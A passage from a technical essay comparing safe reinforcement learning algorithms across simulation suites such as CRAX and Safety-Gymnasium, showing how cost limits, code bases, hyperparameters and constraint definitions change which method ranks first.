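The best method depends on which of the two columns is used. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at staying within the limit, exceeding it only once, with a cost of 25.3, but it rarely earned the most reward. P3O earned the most reward most often but exceeded the limit in more than a quarter of its tests.

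Some of the wins mean little. Both of PPO's wins were on tests where even an agent that ignored cost stayed under the cost limit of 25. One of P3O's wins was on the hardest version of the spider task, where its return was 0.1 and every other method within the limit scored 0.0.

FOCOPS has the most uneven record. On the easiest level of Point Push, it earned a reward of 64.3 at a cost of 24.4, while unconstrained PPO earned 64.5 at a cost of 227.7, so FOCOPS cut the cost by nearly 90% with almost no loss of reward. Its lead there depends partly on the settings, since changing one of them puts its rivals ahead. On the easiest level of Spider Lift, FOCOPS earned 0.4, compared with 15.5 for PPO-Lagrangian and 16.6 for P3O. Its cost of 1.6 was well within the limit, but a spider that barely walks has few chances to incur any.

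The same split appears throughout the table. On the navigation tasks and Reach, FOCOPS had six wins and P3O had one. On locomotion, P3O had seven, FOCOPS had none, and no other method had more than two. FOCOPS would therefore have led if CRAX had left out locomotion, and P3O would have led if it had contained nothing else. The overall order depends on how many tasks of each type the designers included, and they chose four of each.

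### PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS change places

PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS have results on both Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX, so they are the best available check on whether a ranking holds across test suites. The next table compares their published averages. A method wins a test if only it is within the limit, or if both are and it has the higher return. A test is undecided if both methods exceed the limit, or if both are within it and have equal returns. The CRAX navigation column covers Goal, Push and Circle, but not Reach.

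| Pair and suite | Navigation | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian v CPO, Safety-Gymnasium | 10–6, 4 undecided | 4–2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian v FOCOPS, Safety-Gymnasium | 12–2, 6 undecided | 2–3, 1 undecided |
| PPO-Lagrangian v FOCOPS, CRAX | 3–5, 1 undecided | 11–0, 1 undecided |
| PPO-Lagrangian v P3O, CRAX | 6–2, 1 undecided | 2–10 |
| FOCOPS v P3O, CRAX | 5–1, 3 undecided | 1–11 |

The ranking of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS reverses between Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX on both navigation and locomotion. On Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian is far ahead on navigation and FOCOPS is slightly ahead on locomotion. On CRAX, FOCOPS leads on navigation and also beats PPO-Lagrangian at all three levels of Reach, but it has no wins on locomotion.

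Some of these reversals are less solid than others. The 3–2 result on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks rests on small gaps, and Ji and colleagues call the differences in reward between algorithms on those tasks negligible. Some of the CRAX navigation results depend on a very small amount of cost. On the easiest level of Goal, FOCOPS had the higher return, 37.2 to 34.3, but lost because its cost was 25.1. On the hardest level, it had a return of 63.6 but lost to an algorithm with a return of 7.0 because FOCOPS's cost was 26.6.

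The choice of robots also partly explains the navigation reversal. CRAX's published navigation results all use Point. On Safety-Gymnasium, only one of PPO-Lagrangian's 12 navigation wins came with Point, on a task where the two methods' returns were 0.86 and 0.84 of PPO's. On the other three Point tasks, both methods broke the limit and FOCOPS had the higher return. So the two suites don't directly contradict each other about Point. PPO-Lagrangian's other wins came with the ant, the two cars and the four-legged Doggo.

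On Humanoid Velocity in Safety-Gymnasium, FOCOPS earned 71 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian 72 per cent. On the easiest level of the task in CRAX, their returns were 228 and 2,443, or about 4 and 45 per cent of PPO's. Different robots cannot explain the change, because both suites have this task. Episodes are longer in CRAX and the training budget is probably very different, but neither difference obviously accounts for a more than tenfold gap in PPO-Lagrangian's favour. An unsuitable setting for FOCOPS is a more likely cause. Tomilin and colleagues checked how sensitive FOCOPS was to its settings only on Point Goal, Point Push and Reach, so nobody knows whether other values would get its humanoid running.

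### A new suite usually brings new code

CRAX reimplemented all its methods for the new system, so changing the suite changed the code as well as the task, and the code alone can have a large effect. Ji and colleagues ran the same methods on the same tasks with SafePO's code and with older implementations. On the Button task, the Car robot earned 53 per cent of PPO's return at six times the cost limit with the original FOCOPS code, but 4 per cent at 1.2 times the limit with SafePO's version.

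On Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in SafePO, at 1.5 times the limit, but met it in the code that OpenAI released with Safety Gym, at 0.77 times. Its return was also higher in OpenAI's code. FOCOPS exceeded the limit on this task in both of its versions, so PPO-Lagrangian would have won with the older code, but neither method was safe with SafePO's.

Implementation affects an algorithm's results even without a safety constraint. The OmniSafe paper compares ordinary PPO in three libraries on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks. For the ant, the average return was 4,296 in OmniSafe, 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3. For the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, OmniSafe came last with 3,507, behind Tianshou with 6,299 and Stable-Baselines3 with 5,075. A safe method inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its underlying algorithm, so a gap between results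 on two suites may have nothing to do with safety.

### The Ant Velocity check

Tomilin and colleagues examined how closely CRAX's version of one task, Ant Velocity, matches the Safety-Gymnasium version. They chose this task because a standard robot and a single speed limit define it completely, and both suites set that limit at 2.62 metres per second. They trained PPO-Lagrangian for 2 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25, using OmniSafe's default settings on Safety-Gymnasium and their own code on CRAX. To put the returns on the same scale, they switched off CRAX's reward scaling and cut its episodes from 2,000 steps to 1,000.

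Both agents eventually reached a return of about 3,000, with the cost fluctuating around the limit. But the CRAX agent levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and the Safety-Gymnasium agent after about 1.9 million. The CRAX agent also overshot the limit less, and it started from a return of about −10 rather than −175.

The paper names three differences that remained:

- CRAX's physics engine and the ordinary version of MuJoCo resolve contacts between bodies differently.
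- The two versions of PPO have different network sizes and optimiser defaults.
- CRAX squashes each action into the permitted range before using it. OmniSafe passes on the raw action and MuJoCo clips it, so early in training the agent pays a large penalty for extreme commands.

The third accounts for the different starting points. The paper does not separate the effects of the three on learning speed, and it explicitly does not claim that the suites are equivalent step for step.

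This is a useful check on the physics, and new suites rarely include one. But it provides little evidence about rankings because it involves only one safe method. The difference in speed could still change which method wins. If a study had stopped training at 1.2 million steps, a faster learner might have beaten PPO-Lagrangian only on Safety-Gymnasium.

Ant Velocity is also the most favourable case. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made other inherited tasks harder in CRAX. Point Goal and Point Push have more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena, and the target moves at higher levels of Push. They state that absolute scores on these tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

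### Choosing a suite by the code it comes with

Researchers often pick a suite for practical reasons, and the choice can determine which comparisons are possible. One clear example is ESPO, a method from Gu and colleagues that computes which policy change would raise reward and which would lower cost. It collects more simulated experience before the next update when the two changes conflict, and less when they agree.

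They tested ESPO against two families of methods. In Safety-MuJoCo, they compared it with what they call primal methods, which work on the policy directly without a multiplier and include CRPO and its successor PCRPO. In OmniSafe, they compared it with primal-dual methods, which include PPO-Lagrangian and, by their classification, CUP and PCPO, two methods that project the policy back towards the safe set after each update.

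ESPO did well in both Safety-MuJoCo and OmniSafe. On the Reacher task in Safety-MuJoCo, it earned more reward than CRPO and PCRPO, which had difficulty meeting the safety constraint, and it used 5.7 million steps compared with their 8 million. On Hopper Velocity in OmniSafe, it earned the most reward and used 7.3 million steps, compared with 10 million for the other methods. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had difficulty staying within the cost limit on that task. These results are some evidence that ESPO works under more than one definition of cost.

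The baselines ESPO was compared with changed along with the test suite, so no task compares CRPO with PPO-Lagrangian. A reader can't tell from these results which of the two is better, or whether ESPO's margin was larger because of the baseline or the task. The cost limits also varied, from 0.5 on Ant Velocity to 1,400 on a humanoid stand-up task.

Gu and colleagues give two reasons for the arrangement. The first is that Safety-MuJoCo was new and mainly supported primal methods, because adding others takes work. That is understandable, but OmniSafe already had a version of CRPO, so at least one method could have appeared on both sides. The second is that earlier work found that methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and PCPO generally outperform primal ones such as CRPO. That finding may depend on the test suite. In CRAX, CRPO won three tests and PPO-Lagrangian two, although PPO-Lagrangian was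 much better at staying within the limit.

The OmniSafe half of the study also used only velocity tasks, on which Ji and colleagues found that the safe methods performed similarly. Results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how methods differ when they have to navigate around obstacles.

### One suite or several

Zhao and colleagues argue for a single suite, as Ray and colleagues did in 2019, because a unified platform would let researchers test every method under the same controlled conditions. The evidence from different code bases supports them. When two methods share an underlying algorithm, network size and simulator, a reader can attribute with some confidence a difference between them to how they handle safety. Few groups have the resources to retune every baseline on five suites, and a careful comparison on one suite is more useful than careless comparisons on five.

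The drawback of a single suite is that its overall ranking depends on its mix of robots and tasks. One method tested in GUARD adds a safety layer, which uses a learned linear model of cost to replace each action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. On the Goal task with a three-jointed arm, the safety layer had an average cost of 0.5, compared with 2.1 for TRPO-Lagrangian. With the ant, its cost was 46.0, compared with 2.8 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 8.0 for an agent that ignored cost. The linear model is accurate enough for a simple arm but fails on a complicated walking body. In a suite made up only of arms, the safety layer would have ranked above TRPO-Lagrangian, even though it was the most dangerous of the three with the ant.

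Zhao and colleagues rank methods of this type above CPO and the Lagrangian methods for cost reduction in one place and last for safety in another, and each ranking is true for some robots.

Several suites are better than one if the same methods run on all of them, because a researcher can then see whether the methods' order changes. If method A is compared with B on one suite and with C on another, as in the ESPO study, the second suite adds comparisons but doesn't test the first result. The code should stay the same across suites as far as possible. Where it has to change, a check like the one on Ant Velocity should cover at least two competing methods.

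The variety of tasks matters more than the number of suites. FOCOPS and P3O swapped the lead within CRAX, under one physics engine and one code base, because the task changed from steering to walking. Adding Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks to another set of running tasks would not have revealed this swap, but testing one navigation task and one locomotion task would have, if the results were reported separately.

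## How the cost limit and the safety measure decide the winner

Changing the cost limit can change which method wins, even when the robot, task and code stay the same. Spoor and colleagues tested this with Lagrangian methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot circles, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, half-cheetah or ant runs under a speed limit.

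For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, to see how much return it could earn at each level of cost. They then set two cost limits per task and tried to meet each one with the fixed multiplier that should bring the cost to the limit, the ordinary update and the PID update. With eight tasks and ten seeds, this took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs. The table gives the feasible method with the highest return at each limit, and its return.

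| Task | Limits | Winner at the stricter limit | Winner at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 10 and 25 | Fixed, 43.4 | PID, 46.1 |
| Point Goal | 10 and 25 | Ordinary, 6.6 | None |
| Point Button | 10 and 25 | Ordinary, 0.5 | PID, 5.4 |
| Point Push | 10 and 25 | Ordinary, 0.6 | PID, 5.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | 25 and 400 | Ordinary, 1,683 | PID, 1,713 |
| Walker Velocity | 25 and 400 | Ordinary, 3,128 | Ordinary, 3,400 |
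| Half-cheetah Velocity | 25 and 400 | PID, 2,965 | Fixed, 4,089 |
| Ant Velocity | 25 and 400 | PID, 3,332 | Ordinary, 2,727 |

At the stricter limits, the ordinary update wins five tasks and the PID update wins two. At the looser limits, the PID update wins four and the ordinary update wins two. Only the walker has the same winner at both limits, so a researcher who tested one limit per task could have recommended either update.

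Point Push shows how this happens.

| Method | Return at d = 10 | Cost at d = 10 | Return at d = 25 | Cost at d = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 0.88 | 11.88 | 4.96 | 28.05 |
| Ordinary update | 0.59 | 8.88 | 4.38 | 25.35 |
| PID update | 1.98 | 10.68 | 5.49 | 20.36 |

At a limit of 10, the ordinary update wins because it is the only feasible method, although it has the lowest return of the three and its robot has barely learned to push. The PID update has more than three times the return, but its cost exceeds the limit by 0.68. At a limit of 25, only the PID update is feasible, and its win is more convincing because it also has the highest return and the lowest cost. The ordinary update exceeds that limit by 0.35, which is small compared with the variation between seeds.

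On Point Goal, every method's average cost exceeded the limit of 25. The fixed multiplier ended at 25.48, the ordinary update at 25.52 and the PID update at 30.84. With a limit of 26, the fixed multiplier would have won with a return of 23.8.

The PID update did much worse on this task at the stricter limit of 10, finishing with a cost of 27.47. Its coefficients were 350 times smaller than the ordinary update's step size, so its multiplier probably rose too slowly. The results therefore partly reflect the choice of settings, and a faster PID update might have won some of the stricter tests too.

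The fixed multiplier isn't a realistic competitor because finding it required trying all 25 values in the sweep. It still met the cost limit in only nine of 16 tests. On Point Circle, its cost was 4.75, far below the limit of 25.

### The return-cost frontier

Each fixed multiplier in the sweep gives one point on a plot of return against cost. Together the points trace the return-cost frontier, the highest return achieved at each level of cost. The frontier's slope is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost.

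The slope is closely related to the multiplier, λ. An agent that maximises return minus λ times cost should accept more cost as long as each extra unit adds more than λ to the return, and stop where the slope has fallen to λ. A large multiplier therefore leads to a point on a steep, low-cost part of the curve. In Spoor and colleagues' code, λ corresponds less directly to the slope because the code rescales the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient.

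The frontiers have different shapes. The Point Circle frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat. The Point Button frontier has a roughly constant slope. The hopper frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

These shapes affect what a comparison measures. On Point Goal, loosening the limit from 10 to 25 raised the ordinary update's return from 6.6 to 22.8, or about one unit of return for each extra unit of cost. When return rises this steeply, a cautious method loses a lot of return by stopping short of the limit, and the winner tends to be whichever method gets closest without crossing it. On Point Circle, the same change left the ordinary update's return at about 42. A method can stay far below the limit there and lose almost no return, so differences in return depend more on how well each method learns to circle.

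Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at one limit on a steep part of its frontier and one on a flatter part:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Point Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Point Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Point Button | 50 and 150 |
| Point Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper Velocity | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker, half-cheetah and ant Velocity | 5 and 400 |

The list omits the conventional cost limit of 25 and most of the limits in the paper's own comparison, so it doesn't show which update would win at, for example, a limit of 150 on Point Button.

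An empirical frontier depends on the algorithm as well as the task. When Spoor and colleagues repeated the Point Circle sweep with SAC, using 15 multipliers and five seeds, they got a worse trade-off than with PPO. The hopper's second steep stretch is also doubtful on theoretical grounds. Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 and another a cost of 400. An agent that picks between them with equal probability before each episode has an average cost of 212.5 and an average return halfway between theirs. The best achievable curve can therefore never dip below a straight line between two of its points, so its slope can never increase as cost rises. A curve that gets steeper again probably reflects how PPO trained, or the smoothing.

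The ant's results have a similar problem. A looser limit allows every policy that a stricter one does, so the best achievable return cannot fall as the limit rises. But when the limit rose from 25 to 400, the ordinary update's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727, and the PID update's fell from 3,332 to 2,204. At least some of those policies therefore earned well below the best return achievable under their limit.

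Slopes are also hard to compare across tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the velocity tasks are more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their curves are steeper, though they note that the scales of return and cost differ. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make a curve 100 times steeper without changing what the robot has to give up.

### What other researchers found when they moved the limit

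Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each limit on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced its return by much more than raising the limit to 35 increased it, as one would expect if return levels off as the limit rises.

With other methods and tasks, the effect of changing the limit is less predictable. *OmniPiano* (2026), a suite in which simulated robot hands play the piano, trained CPO and CUP with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on the hands' power use. CPO played less accurately under the two strictest limits. CUP was least accurate under the loosest limit, which should have given it the most freedom. Neither method met the strictest limit within 5 million steps. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) ran a Lagrangian version of PPO with limits of 15, 25 and 35 on the hardest level of a task called FormulaOne.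 Tightening the limit only made the agent exceed it by more. The paper used a single seed and a million steps, so this is weak evidence about the method, but it shows that the limit a paper sets may have little effect on the cost it reports.

A limit can also be so strict that it hides differences between methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test of four methods with a limit of 20 on every Safety-Gymnasium task. On Goal, three of them earned between 23 and 25. On Push, all four earned less than 2, and on Button none earned more than 2.62. The researchers concluded that each task needs its own limit. That's reasonable, but researchers could then choose the limits at which their own method wins. Publishing results at several limits, or fixing the limits before training, would reduce that risk.

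*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compares methods without depending on one limit. It discards any method that another beats on both reward and violations, then scores the rest with a weighted sum of the two. It varies the weight across its whole range and chooses as overall winner the method that leads over the largest part of that range. Its plots show where the rankings change with the weight. They are more informative than the overall winner, because a method could lead for most weights and still be a poor choice for a user who cares mainly about safety.

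### A difference of 0.2 in cost

In Tomilin and colleagues' results, FOCOPS lost the easiest level of Point Goal because its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 24.9 was just under it. FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2, slightly more than unconstrained PPO, at a quarter of PPO's cost.

A rerun would have changed the winner. While checking how sensitive the methods were to their settings, Tomilin and colleagues trained FOCOPS again on this task with the same settings, but three seeds instead of ten and 300 million steps instead of 500 million. This time it scored 36.8 at a cost of 24.8, which is safe, and would have beaten PPO-Lagrangian's 33.9.

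Near-ties like this are common because constrained methods aim for the limit. An agent that stays well below it gives up potential return, so a well-tuned method finishes close to 25, and noise determines whether it lands above or below. I checked the final costs of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO on CRAX's navigation tasks and Reach, and more than half were within one unit of the limit.

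 On the hardest level of Reach, CRPO scored 140.0 at a cost that rounds to 25.0, and FOCOPS took the win with 125.4.

Reporting how far each method exceeded the cost limit is more useful than adding a tolerance, which would only move the cutoff from 25 to, say, 25.5. FOCOPS finished the easiest level of Point Circle with a cost of 32.5, which is 7.5 over the limit, but exceeded the limit by only 0.1 on Point Goal. A table that marks both results "unsafe" doesn't show this difference.

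### Limits that an unconstrained agent already meets

On the easiest levels of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway in CRAX, PPO stayed under the cost limit of 25 even though it does not take cost into account, so the limit was not a real constraint there.

| Method | Height return | Height cost | Pathway return | Pathway cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 5,230 | 20.2 | 8,262 | 15.0 |
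| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,793 | 6.4 | 8,974 | 16.6 |
| P3O | 2,329 | 6.9 | 9,137 | 16.2 |
| FOCOPS | 2,564 | 6.4 | 877 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 1,847 | 4.9 | 1,147 | 7.3 |

PPO wins on Height and P3O wins on Pathway, but neither win shows that the method handles a constraint well. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero and rises only when the cost exceeds the limit. Tomilin and colleagues report that this never happened on these two tests, so PPO-Lagrangian should have behaved almost exactly like PPO. Instead, it earned about half as much as PPO on Height and 9 per cent more on Pathway. Differences in implementation or luck in training are more likely explanations for these gaps than safety.

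Whether a limit binds also depends on the agent. In a separate experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC on Humanoid Height without a constraint, and its cost exceeded 25. A test that is uninformative for methods built on PPO may therefore be informative for methods built on SAC.

A cost limit can bind and still barely reduce the return. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained an agent that takes its cost limit as an input, so they could change the limit after training. Changing it barely affected the return on most of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks but clearly affected it on the navigation tasks. Drawing frontiers takes much less training with this kind of agent, since one trained policy can supply several points that would otherwise each need new training runs.

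### Harm on the way to a safe policy

All the verdicts so far concern the end of training. Two methods can finish with the same cost after very different amounts of harm. Tomilin and colleagues measure this with cumulative violation:

cumulative violation = 1 ÷ (d × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the average cost per episode after t training steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. The result is the average excess over the limit as a share of the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent has a cost of 75 for the first half of training and 20 for the second. Its excess is 50 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages 25, so its cumulative violation is 1. Unlike Safety Gym's cost rate, which counts every unsafe step, this measure excludes all cost below the limit.

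They also measure how early each method learns, using the area under its reward curve relative to the best final reward on the task. P3O learned fastest on average, scoring 0.59 against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. FOCOPS learned faster than P3O on Reach, Point Goal and Point Push but barely learned on three of the locomotion tasks. P3O also violated the cost limit most during training on every task with violations except Point Circle.

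Humanoid Velocity is the clearest case. P3O's final cost there was 19.3, so the results table marks it as safe, but its average excess during training was more than the limit itself, which is 25. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so the 500 million training steps contain at least 250,000 episodes. An average excess of 25 over that many episodes adds up to more than 6 million units of cost above the limit.

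The PID version had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. Its final results were similar, so comparing only the finished policies would give little reason to prefer it, but the lower cumulative violation would matter to someone training a physical robot.

### Average, chance, tail and per-step constraints

Even a complete frontier uses average cost, which can hide rare but very bad episodes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint. Four types account for most of the differences that affect a comparison. In the table, C is the total cost of one episode.

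| Constraint | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Rare episodes with a very high cost |
| Chance | P(any unsafe state in the episode) ≤ δ | Any amount of harm within the permitted share of episodes |
| Tail risk, here as expected excess | E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ ε | Costs up to b in every episode |
| Per-step | Cost of each step ≤ ξ, with probability 1 | Repeated small costs, each within the threshold |

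A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can enforce a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 guarantees that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain an unsafe step. But a policy can meet that chance constraint and still exceed the limit. If 5 per cent of episodes contain 200 unsafe steps each and the rest contain none, the expected number is 10. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point more generally, stating that a suitable cost function can imply the probabilistic constraint but that the two problems are not equivalent. A limit of 25 gives no useful guarantee, since a policy can meet it while being unsafe at some point in every episode.

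Moghimi and Ávila Pires give the best numbers on how the choice of constraint changes the winner. They compared five versions of their agent on the easier Car Goal task with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds and 1,000 test episodes for each. The versions differ in whether they penalise average cost or only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the limit, and in whether they train for a single limit or a range of limits.

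| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, single limit | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost, single limit, cannot see its remaining allowance | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, range of limits | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, range of limits | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess cost, single limit | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

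All five are feasible under the usual rule, and the version in the top row wins with a return of 36.8. If at most 10 per cent of episodes may exceed the limit of 25, the winner is the excess-cost version trained on a range of limits. If at most 1 per cent may, only the version in the bottom row qualifies. Safer behaviour can come with little loss of return. Among the versions trained on a range of limits, penalising excess instead of average cost reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 36.4 to 9.4 per cent, while the return fell by 0.7.

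*SHAPO* (2026), which modifies how existing safe methods update their policies, reports a similar result for training. On two walking tasks, the unmodified methods reduced average cost but still had some episodes with very high costs. Only the modified versions consistently reduced the highest costs.

Adding different dangers together hides information in a similar way. On the harder Car Goal task, the cost combines entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases moving. In one experiment, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each danger its own limit. When they relaxed only the hazard limit, the hazard cost rose from 2.66 to 5.89, while the two vase costs hardly changed. A total cost of 10 could therefore come mostly from hazards or mostly from vases, and both count as equally bad under a single limit.

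Some methods aim for a stricter standard than the one researchers use to score them. PPOSauté, one of CRAX's baselines, tries to keep the cost of every episode within the limit. Any policy that did this would also meet the limit on average. PPOSauté exceeded the limit on average in three-quarters of the CRAX tests, so it missed its own target in those tests too. Its results depend largely on one setting, the discount on its remaining budget. When Tomilin and colleagues raised this from 0.95 to 0.999 on Point Goal, the return fell from 36.9 to −0.6 and the cost fell from 99.8 to 0.2.

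Per-step methods apply the constraint more locally. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the single multiplier with a neural network that sets a separate penalty for each state. They argue that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. In their tests on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, P3O and CRPO struggled to satisfy the constraints even on the easier Goal tasks.

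P3O had the most wins in CRAX, which doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results because the test conditions differed. Zhang and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.1 on the expected future cost from each state, which is far stricter than an average of 25 per episode. They also trained for 4 million steps, compared with 500 million in CRAX. P3O learns only from fresh experience, so short training puts it at a disadvantage against methods that reuse stored experience. Zhang and colleagues' own method aims for safety at each step but doesn't guarantee it, because it relies on learned estimates of future cost.

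### Methods with hard guarantees

A hard guarantee requires knowledge of the system that ordinary constrained methods don't need. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes how methods with this guarantee work. Before the agent acts, a safety check uses a model of the system to calculate every state the action could lead to, allowing for disturbances within known bounds. The action passes only if all those states are safe and each leaves the agent with another safe action next. The check may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the model covers everything the real system can do.

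The methods handle unsafe actions differently. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for one that has passed the check, such as a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Action projection uses the safe action closest to the one the agent selected. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. They used ten seeds and five learning algorithms, including versions of PPO, DQN and SAC, and gave all three approaches the same set of safe states. The provably safe agents never violated the safety requirements, while the unprotected agents did so even after their training had converged. On the quadrotor, action replacement earned the most reward of the three on average. Penalising the agent whenever the check changed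 its action raised the reward further, above the average of the unprotected agents.

Every protected agent had zero violations, so the researchers compared them by intervention rate. For replacement and projection, this is the share of steps on which the check changed the action. Masking never changes an action, so its rate measures the size of the set of safe actions. The intervention rate therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for every method, even though all three have the same guarantee.

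These experiments date from 2022 and used small systems. One exact technique for calculating safe states is impractical above about four state dimensions, and the researchers' own implementation needed too much computation for high-dimensional systems. The method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues handles more complicated bodies, such as the ant, without a model of their dynamics, but it loses the safety guarantee during training.

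Average cost can't rank a provably safe method against PPO-Lagrangian fairly, because the choice of limit decides the winner in advance. At a limit of 25, a cost of zero counts no more than a cost of 25, so the provably safe method loses if its caution has reduced its return at all. At a limit of zero, PPO-Lagrangian loses as soon as it takes one unsafe step, however high its return. The provably safe method also needs a reliable model, while PPO-Lagrangian learns from experience, including unsafe experience. A user without a model therefore can't choose the provably safe method, whatever its return.

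The guarantee of zero violations depends on the model and on the definition of safety. If the real quadrotor meets a stronger gust than the model allows for, the guarantee no longer applies. In driving, researchers often prove a weaker property called legal safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by another road user does not count as a violation. A collision rate includes these collisions, so a car can be provably safe in this sense and still have a rate above zero.

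## What happens when baselines are rerun and retuned

Changing a single training setting can change which method wins a comparison, even when the task, cost limit and code stay the same. The clearest published example is a sweep by Tomilin and colleagues on the easiest level of CRAX's Point Push. They trained four safe methods for 300 million steps with three seeds, changing one setting at a time. The table shows the results of lowering PPO's clip, which limits how far an update can usefully move the policy. Each cell gives the return, with the cost in brackets. FOCOPS doesn't use the clip, so it has only one result.

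| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO with the PID multiplier | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | – | – |

At the default clip, FOCOPS got twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian at about the same cost. At a clip of 0.1, all three PPO-based methods got a reward above 80 and FOCOPS came last. Under a strict cost limit of 25, FOCOPS ranks first at a clip of 0.3, the PID version at 0.2 and PPO-Lagrangian at 0.1. The switch from the PID version to PPO-Lagrangian means little because it depends on cost differences of 0.1 or 0.2, but FOCOPS's fall from first place is large.

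Three seeds are few, but luck is unlikely to explain a jump to 81.2. PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6 and 32.1 in two other sets of 500-million-step runs at the default clip.

### What the clip does

PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy and then passes over the batch several times (six in CRAX), adjusting the policy as it goes. For each action in the batch, it computes

ρ = probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy

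and it maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is the setting in the table. If an action went well, making it more likely increases PPO's objective, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. For an action that starts with a probability of 20 per cent, that limit on one batch is 26 per cent when ε is 0.3 and 22 per cent when ε is 0.1.

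This formula has no separate term for the cost or the cost limit. In PPO-Lagrangian, the advantage combines reward and cost, weighted by the multiplier, and the clip applies to this combination just as it would to reward alone. Consistent with this, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose only from 24.6 to 24.9 while its return more than tripled. The multiplier held the cost near the limit at both clip sizes, and the smaller clip made the robot better at pushing.

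Ordinary PPO's results also suggest that the default clip was holding back learning in general. With that clip and no constraint, PPO earned 64.5 on this task in 500 million steps, while PPO-Lagrangian with a clip of 0.1 earned 81.2 in fewer steps and stayed within the limit. An unconstrained agent could use the same policy, so 64.5 must be well below what such an agent could earn. CRAX took its default settings from Brax, an earlier simulator, whose defaults suited robots learning to walk and run without constraints.

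A paper that kept the default clip would have reported that FOCOPS earns twice PPO-Lagrangian's return at equal safety, and would probably have credited the way FOCOPS handles the constraint. CRAX's main results do keep the default, and three of FOCOPS's six wins there came on the three levels of Push. CRAX also reports the sweep, so readers can see the problem. But the sweep covers only the easiest level of three tasks, and it can't show how many of the six wins would remain with a smaller clip.

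The effect was much weaker on Point Goal, where all four methods ended between 36.8 and 37.4 with a clip of 0.1. On Reach, the smaller clip raised P3O's return from 28.9 to 116.4, compared with 112.9 for FOCOPS and 108.7 for PPO-Lagrangian. It also reduced P3O's cost from 32.2 to 22.1. A setting unrelated to safety can therefore sometimes determine whether a method meets the cost limit, as well as affect its return.

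### Equal settings are not equal chances

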